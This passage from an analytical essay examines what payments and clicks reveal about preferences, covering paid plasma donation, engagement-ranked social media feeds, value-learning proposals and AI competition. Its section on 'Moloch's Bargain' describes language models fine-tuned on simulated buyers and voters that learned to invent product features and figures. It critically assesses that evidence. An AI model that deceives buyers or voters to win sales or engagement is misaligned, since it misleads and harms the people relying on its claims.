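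Radin's argument applies fairly weakly to plasma, because the body replaces it within days and few people think of it as part of their identity. Satz's argument applies much better. In a CEPR article, economists who oppose a European ban on payment note that labour law usually protects poor workers with a minimum wage, not a cap on earnings. Jaworski adds that donors get 20 to 30 percent of the roughly $200 that a litre sells for, and that a ban would cut their share to zero. These are good arguments against a ban, but they don't answer someone who accepts Satz's diagnosis and wants higher fees, fewer permitted visits or better welfare payments instead.

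### Whether money has to mean that

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject the corruption argument in *Markets Without Limits* (2015). They argue that convention determines what a payment expresses, just as it determines what a word means. Many people in the nineteenth century thought life insurance put an indecent price on a husband's death, but today buying it is seen as responsible. They conclude that if a convention makes paying for plasma feel degrading, and patients go without medicine as a result, we should change the convention.

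Jaworski's 2025 article points out that we pay nurses and firefighters and still honour them. Money also doesn't have to be a price for the thing itself. A priest who accepts a fee for a funeral is not selling the funeral, and plasma companies likewise say they are paying for donors' time and trouble. Jaworski also argues that if a laboratory could make perfect artificial plasma, we would surely close the donation centres rather than keep them open to promote solidarity, so solidarity cannot be their main purpose.

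The Italian donors who would accept a voucher but not cash of the same value support the claim about convention. They also show that the reply is incomplete, because an arbitrary convention can still govern what people do, and no single clinic or donor can change it. Pointing out that flags are only cloth does not make burning one to keep warm a neutral act. Until the convention changes, a blood service that offers cash must deal with donors who feel insulted by the offer.

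Plasma pay varies with the plasma's value to the company, as a price would, whereas a fee for donors' time would be about the same every week. Hill reports that pay can reach $200 a visit during severe shortages, and that centres pay more to people who return often, partly because rules prevent them from using a first donation until a second one passes its tests.

The thought experiment about artificial plasma shows that solidarity is not a sufficient reason to collect plasma, but it could still be a reason to prefer one way of collecting it. Conventions don't affect Satz's argument, because a seller could still be facing eviction even if everyone came to see selling plasma as honourable.

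### What a $50 sale reveals

Suppose that someone who earns $15,000 a year sells plasma for $50 and spends the money on groceries. An observer may want to infer what the seller's time or body is worth to them. Let t be the value they put on the 90 minutes, d the discomfort, h the health risk as they see it, and g the satisfaction of helping a patient, all in dollars. The sale shows that

t + d + h − g ≤ 50

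Accepting $50 puts an upper limit on the seller's willingness to accept (WTA) for the whole visit, which combines the unknown values of time, discomfort, risk and the satisfaction of helping. At full-time hours, $15,000 a year is about $7.50 an hour, so a 90-minute visit might take $11.25 worth of time. That leaves at most $38.75 for the discomfort and risk, minus the satisfaction. If a seller gets $30 worth of satisfaction from helping, the discomfort and risk could be as high as $68.75. An observer who sees only the payment cannot tell a seller like this from one who gets no satisfaction and minds the discomfort and risk less.

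Accepting payment for plasma is, by itself, weak evidence of how much a seller cares about patients, because sellers have different motives. In *Donating plasma for good reasons*, Cox (2026) describes going to a paying clinic in Winnipeg almost every week for 15 years after seeing a baby's picture in an advertisement. For *How Plasma Donations Are Helping to Pay Some Americans' Bills*, Lee (2025) interviewed a radiation therapist in Texas who wanted spending money and also liked the thought of helping cancer patients. Another seller, in Ohio, nearly fainted on the first visit, continued after a rest, and spent the $125 on gas and food.

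The dollars themselves are harder to interpret, because $50 is worth more to someone who has almost nothing left. Suppose that four people find the visit equally unpleasant and differ only in how much money they can lay their hands on before payday. Under the logarithmic model, the least payment each would accept is proportional to that amount:

| Money available until payday | Least payment for the visit |
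|---|---|
| $200 | $50 |
| $500 | $125 |
| $2,000 | $500 |
| $10,000 | $2,500 |

An observer who looked only at price would conclude that the last person valued their body fifty times as highly as the first. The model exaggerates the gap for people who can borrow cheaply, since they can spend more than they have in hand, but many plasma sellers can't borrow cheaply.

In *Blood Money*, Dooley and Gallagher (2022) found from national surveys that people who sell plasma tend to be younger and poorer than others, with less education, lower savings and worse credit. About 64 percent used the money mainly for essentials or emergencies, 6 percent to repay debt and 19 percent for non-essentials. Many could not do gig work instead because they had no car or lacked the skills. The published version (Dooley and Gallagher, 2024) reports that demand for payday loans, which typically charge 400 percent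 interest a year, fell by over 13 percent among young borrowers after a plasma centre opened nearby.

Crime data are consistent with this. Kang, McConnell and Zapryanova estimate that crime falls by 12 percent in a city after a plasma centre opens, and by more in poorer areas, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Role of Blood Plasma Donation Centers in Crime Reduction* (2025). That effect is surprisingly large given that only 2 to 3 percent of households sold plasma in 2019, so its direction is more believable than its size.

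An observer can safely conclude that the seller preferred the visit and $50 to the other options open to them that day. If they understood the risks, closing the centre and changing nothing else would make them worse off. The same reasoning led Sunstein to oppose making Smith buy a television, and it is useful to anyone deciding whether to ban the trade. The sale doesn't show that the deal was fair, or that the seller would accept it with another $500 in the bank.

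The condition about understanding the risks is hard to meet. Dooley and Gallagher say their results cannot show whether sellers are better off, because neither they nor the sellers know how much harm giving plasma does. In a trial that MacKay and colleagues describe, men who gave twice a week, as American rules allow, ended with low average levels of an antibody that fights infection. Few studies follow donors for long. In 2026 Grifols stopped collecting plasma throughout Canada after two people died following donations in Winnipeg. Health Canada found no link between the deaths and the donations, but The Canadian Press' *Grifols says plasma donor safety was not compromised* (2026) reports that the regulator halted collection at one clinic over compliance problems.

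Repeated sales are better evidence on some points than others. About a fifth of sellers go only once, and 10 percent go 40 times or more in six months. Someone on a fortieth visit is unlikely to be mistaken about the discomfort of the needle, but knows no more than a beginner about the effects after ten years. They may also keep coming back because they are still short of money, not because they mind selling less than the people who stopped.

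To separate need from attitude, an observer would have to see how the same person responds when their finances change. If sellers stop coming after a pay rise, or only come in the week the rent is due, then the $50 mostly measured how badly they needed cash. If they carry on as Cox did, they probably had other motives. A plasma company has little reason to find out which is true. Hill reports that centres are more likely to open where there are many payday lenders and pawn shops, even after accounting for local poverty and unemployment. An AI system that chose sites by the lowest payment people would accept could choose the same neighbourhoods, without any information about whether the people there mind the needle less.

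## Social media feeds that learn from clicks

Plasma companies use payments to learn what people will accept. Most social media companies don't charge users, so they learn from which posts people click, how long they watch and what they reply to. A program then fills each person's feed with posts likely to hold more of their attention. This approach assumes that how people spend their time shows what they value. Researchers have now compared the resulting feeds with what users say they want.

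### How attention becomes a ranking

Engagement ranking means ordering posts by how likely the user is to react to them. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's program in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting a tweet, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. The program multiplies the chance of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

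score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

A feed's ranking depends heavily on how it weights each predicted response. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that X, formerly Twitter, weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it, but a 2 percent chance each of liking and replying to an insult aimed at their political party. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.235 and the insult scores 0.56. The insult ranks above the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

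Spending attention is like spending money because a minute spent on one post can't be spent on anything else. Attention has the advantage that everyone gets 24 hours a day, so the rich can't outbid the poor. This makes it more like the food banks' shares than like dollars, although an hour still matters more to a student with an exam tomorrow than to someone with nothing to do. The main weakness is that people often linger on a post without deciding to, whereas a food bank decides what to bid.

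### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

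The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological scores:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
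| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. But users only slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. If time were a good measure of value, users should have clearly preferred the tweets it selected.

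Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person by choosing the ten tweets they most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A larger pool of tweets might have allowed a better feed, since the engagement ranking had picked about half of the twenty.

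### Audits since then

The audit describes Twitter just before it became X, but newer work suggests the mismatch has persisted. Epstein and colleagues collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and the researchers compared these with users' stated values. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15, so the algorithm tended slightly to favour values users said they cared about less.

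The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values, but the posts that Democrats replied to did not, probably because they were arguing with them. This is a problem for the idea that attention is a payment, because an angry reply takes more effort than a like. A program that treats effort as a sign of value will treat that reply as a sign that the user wants more of what made them angry. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, and if that share holds for the 961 reactions the researchers could label, they had about 65 replies.

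A feed can also change the behaviour it learns from. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative by about 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. A list of followed accounts therefore doesn't reliably show what someone wanted before they used the algorithmic feed.

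The same experiment found no effect on users' wellbeing or on how warmly they felt towards each party. The resentment that Milli and colleagues recorded after single tweets may not last, and a feed that people say they don't want doesn't necessarily make them unhappy.

TikTok gives its users less control over what they see. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts and found that exposure to partisan videos differed systematically between accounts set up with Republican content and those set up with Democratic content. This is useful evidence about the algorithm, but it can't show whether the feed matches what users value, because fake accounts have no values.

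### More use and less welfare

Social media companies profit from attention, but a platform could misread what its users want even if it were trying only to make them happy, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

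In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self may keep scrolling anyway, with probability p after each post. Let v be what a post is worth while the reflective self still wants more, and let W be what the user could have gained by doing something else in that time. The average visit then has

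posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers the posts they couldn't resist. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| | q | p | Posts viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
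| No temptation | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some temptation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Strong temptation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very strong temptation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even stronger temptation | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| No temptation, more lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Making posts very tempting nearly doubles the length of a visit but destroys 90 percent of its value, while keeping users interested for longer doubles both the length and the value. Someone who sees only how long people stay can't tell these two changes apart. The table also shows why a heavy user might suddenly delete an app. More temptation produces longer visits until the user decides the app is no longer worth opening.

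Temptation isn't always bad. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 2 to 2.5, the user would view 11 posts instead of 10 and welfare would rise from 10 to 14. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a platform has to find out what kind of content it is serving, just as a host should refill the salad but perhaps not the crisps. How often users return is one clue, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some gain, and in the table they would return for a gain of 1 as well as a gain of 10.

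### Behaviour that fits opposite values

Kleinberg and colleagues' model counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They state this assumption openly, and they couldn't have learned it from the user's behaviour, because someone who scrolls until one in the morning may love scrolling or may want to sleep but struggle to stop.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes, neither of which can be observed directly. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some pattern of mistakes would make a person with those wants behave that way. The scroller could even hate every minute, if they always pick the option they like least.

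This problem is harder than the earlier example of the driver who avoids a bridge. There, an observer could learn more by waiting until the city abolished the toll, because the observer assumed the driver chose sensibly. Without some such assumption, every new observation fits the rival explanations equally well.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. One of the simplest explanations is that people want exactly what they do at every moment and never make mistakes. An account in which someone wants to sleep, underestimates how late it is and gives in to impulses is longer because it has to describe the mistakes. Reversing both the wants and the mistakes produces an account about as simple as that one. Engagement ranking comes close to assuming that nobody makes mistakes. Preferring simple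 explanations wouldn't rule out that assumption, although most people who have stayed up too late know it is wrong.

It may still be possible to infer what people want despite the proof. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people regularly judge each other to be irrational and often agree in these judgments, so they must share some assumptions about what mistakes look like. A developer has to build such assumptions into a system and cannot expect more data to supply them. Surveys don't avoid the problem entirely, because answering a question is also behaviour, and someone has to assume that the answer is sincere.

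### Students who would pay to have everyone leave

Even if the assumptions are right and each user knows exactly what a platform is worth to them, adding up their valuations can give the wrong answer. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found this in a survey of American college students about TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2023.

They first asked how much users would have to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. This is their willingness to accept (WTA). A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a chosen student who had asked for less than the offer would receive the full offer and have to leave. Asking for more than the true amount could therefore only lose the student a good deal. Next, users said what they would need if the other participating students at their college had also been asked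 to leave for money. Finally, they chose between having all the participating students leave, including themselves, and having everyone stay. The averages among users were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To leave when others have been asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| To have everyone leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
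| Share who would pay to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

Students who didn't use the platforms would pay even more to have others leave, $65 on average for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

The TikTok figures are consistent if being the only one without TikTok is worse than a campus without it. Take the average user, and set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero:

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
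|---|---|---|
| The student uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| The student does not | −$79 | $0 |

The student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if they stay and by $39 if they leave. Everyone therefore uses it and ends up at −$24, when each would have had $0 if nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. An agreement to leave would be hard to keep, because each student would like to be one of the few who still had the app.

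If an economist asks 100 such students about quitting TikTok while the others stay, their valuations add up to 100 × $55, or $5,500 of benefit every four weeks. But the students would gain $2,400 between them if TikTok disappeared from the campus. This gap can arise even if they all answer honestly, judge their own interests correctly and are equally rich. Each $55 compares using TikTok with being left out while the other 99 students keep using it, so the total doesn't measure how the students would fare if nobody used it. Asking about quitting alone is the right way to predict whether a student will delete the app, but not to decide whether the students are better off because it exists.

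People with perfect self-control can fall into the trap too, though a lack of self-control may make it worse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user never expects to lose from opening the app, because staying away does no harm. Bursztyn and colleagues drop that assumption. When they asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which people rarely use out of fear of being left out, and users placed a large positive value on everyone having them. That makes it less likely that students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies.

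The exact amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. The mass departure required two-thirds of the students at a college to sign up, and it never took place. Students in the Instagram study thought it had about a 45 percent chance of happening, so their answers were only partly hypothetical. The Instagram result is also much less decisive, since most Instagram users would not have paid to have everyone leave.

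In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a platform can increase demand by making life worse for people who aren't on it, and they favour regulating features that do this. If TikTok made non-users feel $15 more excluded, the average user would need to be paid $70 to leave instead of $55. An AI system trained to maximise such individual valuations would be rewarded for this change, even though it made every non-user worse off without improving any user's experience.

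### Learning what people endorse on reflection

If clicks and individual valuations can both mislead, a developer could try to learn people's values more directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value". (Gabriel, whose doubts about revealed preferences came up earlier, is a co-author.) A preference ranking records only that someone chose one thing over another. A thick model also represents why the choice mattered to the person, and its rules about what can count as a value allow it to exclude impulses, addictions and passing fashions.

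One complaint about social media feeds is that information about what users want is lost at each step. A user wants meaningful connection, the feed records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure may be a reasonable summary of the one before, but revenue doesn't show whether the user connected with anyone.

The most developed of these methods, by Klingefjord and colleagues, defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If asked for their preferences, people might disagree about what she should do. The model instead asks what they would pay attention to when wording a reply, and they may say it should be kind or supportive. When two values conflict,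 participants can look for a broader one that explains when each should come first. For example, respect for the other person might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

In a feed, such a system might learn that a user's evenings online are good when they end in a conversation with a friend. It could then rank posts by how likely they are to start one, and treat an hour of scrolling without one as a failure. This would supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide. The approach is still mostly a proposal, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that few working systems exist.

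### Who decides which choices count

One objection is that the proposal is paternalistic. If a user tells the interviewer that they want to keep up with friends, but then spends every evening watching celebrity gossip, a feed that hides the gossip overrules a choice that harms nobody. Edelman and colleagues reply that their models restrict only the form of values, as grammar restricts the form of sentences but not what people say. This reply is not entirely convincing, because somebody still has to judge the content of the user's values when deciding whether the gossip is a passing taste or part of how they enjoy life.

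Much of the worry goes away if the user makes the decision and can reverse it. A person who asks a feed to stop after half an hour is not being overruled when it stops. But offering a choice isn't enough to show what people want. X let its users switch to a chronological feed in 2023, and 76 percent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed was the default, so nobody knows how many had chosen it.

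Another objection is that people describe themselves as better than they are. It is easier to say that one values serious journalism than to spend an evening reading it. Epstein and colleagues' data are consistent with this objection, since reposts, which a user's followers can see, matched stated values better than likes did. But Milli and colleagues' participants did not flatter themselves much, since the feed built from their ratings still contained plenty of attacks on their opponents. Stated preferences can therefore be sincere and still produce a feed that is bad for other people.

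The interview may also create some of the values it records. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they chose, rated or priced the options, and argues that asking about preferences helps form them. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems that take instructions from long conversations, where it becomes hard to distinguish what users want from suggestions they merely accepted. A language model that interviews people about their values could have the same problem.

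Willingness to pay can help here if people are asked about the right alternative. Many TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' study said they would rather live without the platform, though they may have said so only to sound sensible. But when the choice was between keeping things as they were and having everyone leave, 60 percent also chose to have everyone leave, and many would have given up money to make that happen. Similarly, a user who pays $5 a month for an app that blocks their feed after eleven at night has given better evidence of wanting to sleep than one who only says so. If the same user unlocks the feed every night, the evidence becomes ambiguous, because the payments and clicks would look the same whether they were giving in to temptation or had changed their mind.

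## Language models trained to win sales

A language model can write a message itself and learn which wording makes people buy, whereas a social media feed chooses among posts that other people have written. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over customers, voters and social media users, and found that the models became less honest in most comparisons. The evidence on sales, however, is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

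### How the models learned from buyers

The two models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, each model read the Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two short pitches for it, with instructions to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the pitches. In the other tasks, the models turned a candidate's biography into a campaign speech, or a news article into a social media post.

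El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. Training then makes the winner more likely by minimising

loss = −log P(winning pitch, given the description)

Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each customer wrote about the pitches:

loss = −log P(winning pitch, given the description) − sum of log P(each customer's comment, given the description and both pitches)

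A win shows only which pitch did better, but a customer's comment might show that they liked the part about battery life and found the slogan annoying. Neither formula has a term for whether the pitch is true.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked for sales pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. It checked the speeches and posts for figures that were not in the source, populist language and encouragement of dangerous behaviour. In its pitch for a Garmin watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

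### What happened to honesty

The table gives the share of messages the grader flagged. The gain is how many percentage points above 50 percent the trained model scored against its untrained version. RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TFB for text feedback.

| Task and fault | Model | Gain (RFT / TFB) | Before | After RFT | After TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
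| | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
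| Social media: encouraging harm | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Averaged across the two methods, the flagged share rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which also became more popular after training but contained fewer invented figures.

The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. For Llama, that rise was from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. The two figures come from different methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0 percent. Every customer had to choose one of the two pitches, so no pitch could increase total sales.

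El and Zou had GPT-4o grade everything three times, and its grades for Llama's pitches were noisy. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the original pitches as misleading, and 28, 26 and 26 of those written after text feedback. The increase for Qwen under rejection fine-tuning is firmer, because the lowest of the three counts after training was higher than the highest count before it. In the main experiment, misrepresentation therefore clearly rose only for Qwen, which gained almost no sales.

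Results from a second set of simulated customers better support a link between win rate and misrepresentation. These customers were described only by age, sex, education level, income and place of residence, with no life story. With them, text feedback raised Llama's win rate by 7.1 points and misrepresentation from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, a difference that appeared in every round of grading. Other results did not carry over to this audience. On average, invented figures in campaign speeches stayed level, and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

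The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback nearly tripled the share with invented figures. In the paper's example, a post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. The test for invented figures is crude, since it counts any number missing from the source, even a correct one. The populism test is even cruder, because it relies on phrases such as "take back", which a candidate might sincerely want to use.

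### Whether real buyers agree

El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's pitches for 49 products, one written before training with text feedback and one after, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 judgements, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. The significance test treats all 925 judgements as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. It is still decent evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people.

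False claims can't explain most of that gain. The grader flagged 2.6 percent of pitches, and even if those had won all of their votes instead of half, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points. The rest came from pitches that the grader passed. Some of those may have described the product better, and others may have used phrases too vague to be false, like "high-quality materials". Nobody asked the participants whether they had learned anything accurate about the product.

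The simulated customers also never received what they bought, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone, send it back or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication and so reduce it. Some of the customers were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so their simulated preferences are hard to check. Human labels agreed with the grader on 18 of 20 sales pitches, which is reassuring about obvious cases, but 20 pitches are far too few to validate a difference of a third of a percentage point.

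### How a false claim raises willingness to pay

The experiment didn't measure willingness to pay, because no customer named a price. But willingness to pay has the same weakness. People usually have to pay before they find out what a product is like, so the amount they are willing to pay depends on the benefit they expect.

A seller can raise willingness to pay by improving the product or by raising the buyer's expectations. Suppose a plastic watch case is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $4 to make, while a silicone one is worth $18 and costs $7. The buyer assumes a case is plastic unless the seller says otherwise, and the price is $2 less than the buyer would pay.

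| | WTP | Price | Real worth to buyer | Buyer's gain | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic, described honestly | $10 | $8 | $10 | $2 | $4 |
| Silicone, described honestly | $18 | $16 | $18 | $2 | $9 |
| Plastic, described as silicone | $18 | $16 | $10 | −$6 | $12 |

The false claim doubles the price and turns the buyer's $2 gain into a $6 loss. It moves $8 from the buyer to the seller and creates no value, since their combined gain is $6 either way. A system given only payment data can't distinguish the real silicone case from the fake one, because both sell for $16. A system also given profit data would rank the fake higher. El and Zou's models could change only the pitch, not the product.

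Changing what buyers believe isn't wrong in itself. If the case really were silicone and the old pitch had left that out, a buyer who would have refused to pay $16 could read the new pitch, buy the case and gain $2. But a reward based on purchases is the same whether the claim about silicone is true or false.

It would help to delay the reward and count only payments that buyers don't claim back. If a share q of the deceived buyers return the case, the false pitch brings in $16 × (1 − q) per sale against $8 for the honest one, so lying earns less than honesty once more than half of them return it. But many people won't bother over a $6 loss, and some never find out they were deceived. Someone who buys a useless vitamin pill may feel fine anyway and credit the pill.

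### When competition protects the user

Rival sellers might work better than refunds, since a competitor has a reason to point out that the case is plastic. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user who consults several misaligned AIs can do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned AI, under a condition they call market alignment.

Let u(a, y) be what the user gets from taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be what the competing AIs, or the companies behind them, get. The condition is that some set of weights w₁, w₂, …, none negative and adding up to one, together with a constant c, satisfies

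−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. In words, some weighted mix of the AIs' interests comes within ε of the user's interests. Nobody needs to know the weights. Collina and colleagues consider an equilibrium, where no AI could do better by changing only its own behaviour. If an aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, they show, the user ends up at most 2ε worse off than with that AI.

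Their example is a doctor who takes advice from AIs that drug companies run. Suppose there are two companies. Both want patients to recover, but each would also like the doctor to prescribe its own drug rather than its rival's. What one gains from favouritism the other loses, so the average of their interests is exactly the doctor's interest, and ε is zero. Now suppose both AIs give vague advice and the doctor prescribes Company A's drug too often:

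| | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague advice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Full information | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Company B gains 0.5 if its AI tells the doctor everything, so the vague advice can't last. The general proof works the same way. When the user is doing worse than they could with an aligned AI, the weighted average of the AIs' interests is also lower than it could be, so at least one AI gains by changing its behavior.

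El and Zou's sellers fail the condition because each gained only when the customer chose its product. A weighted mix of two such interests doesn't depend on whether the product is good, whatever the weights, so it can't match the interests of a buyer who cares about quality. The drug companies meet the condition because, all else being equal, they prefer the better treatment.

The condition also fails when all the AIs are biased in the same direction. Suppose each drug company gets an extra 0.2 whenever the patient takes any drug rather than none. This shared bias doesn't cancel out. Setting c to −0.1 halves the largest error but still leaves ε at 0.1, so the guarantee allows the doctor's result to fall short by 0.2. For a mild illness that needs no drug, that could be the entire benefit of good advice.

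Even when the condition holds, having rivals isn't enough if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, in a court where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, the largest share that still leaves acquittal reasonable. The two lawyers' interests add up to the judge's, but the judge averages 1.67 points instead of 2, no better than by convicting everybody.

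The proof also assumes a very capable user who knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says. If a seller calls every case silicone, such a user learns nothing from the word, and their WTP for the plastic case stays at $10. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption. Their model also assumes that the AIs share the same information, but a seller may not know what a rival's watch case is made of.

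The researchers tested whether a good mix of interests is likely to exist. They asked a model to rate films under 100 differently worded prompts and compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted mix of the 100 sets of ratings had over 70 percent less squared error than the best single set, although a plain average did worse than the best single set. This supports the idea that the flaws of different AIs can offset one another. But all 100 prompts were meant to produce ratings like an ordinary viewer's, and companies selling to that viewer have other aims.

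The 2ε guarantee also holds if the user tries all the AIs, compares the outcomes, and then relies on the best one. An employer that runs a trial before signing a contract comes fairly close to this. El and Zou's customers, by contrast, chose between pitches before there were any outcomes to compare.

### Auctions for influence over an answer

A person talking to a seller's chatbot at least knows that it works for the seller. Researchers have also designed auctions in which advertisers pay to influence what a general assistant writes. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed holding an auction for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each advertiser has a language model that represents what it would like the text to contain, and a bid that determines its influence. Suppose an answer is about to name a holiday destination, and the auction averages the models' probabilities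 in proportion to the bids. A hotel chain bids $3 and its model gives "Crete" a probability of 80 percent. An airline bids $1 and its model gives "Crete" 20 percent. The answer then names Crete with probability ¾ × 80 + ¼ × 20, or 65 percent, a calculation that doesn't include the traveller's own preference.

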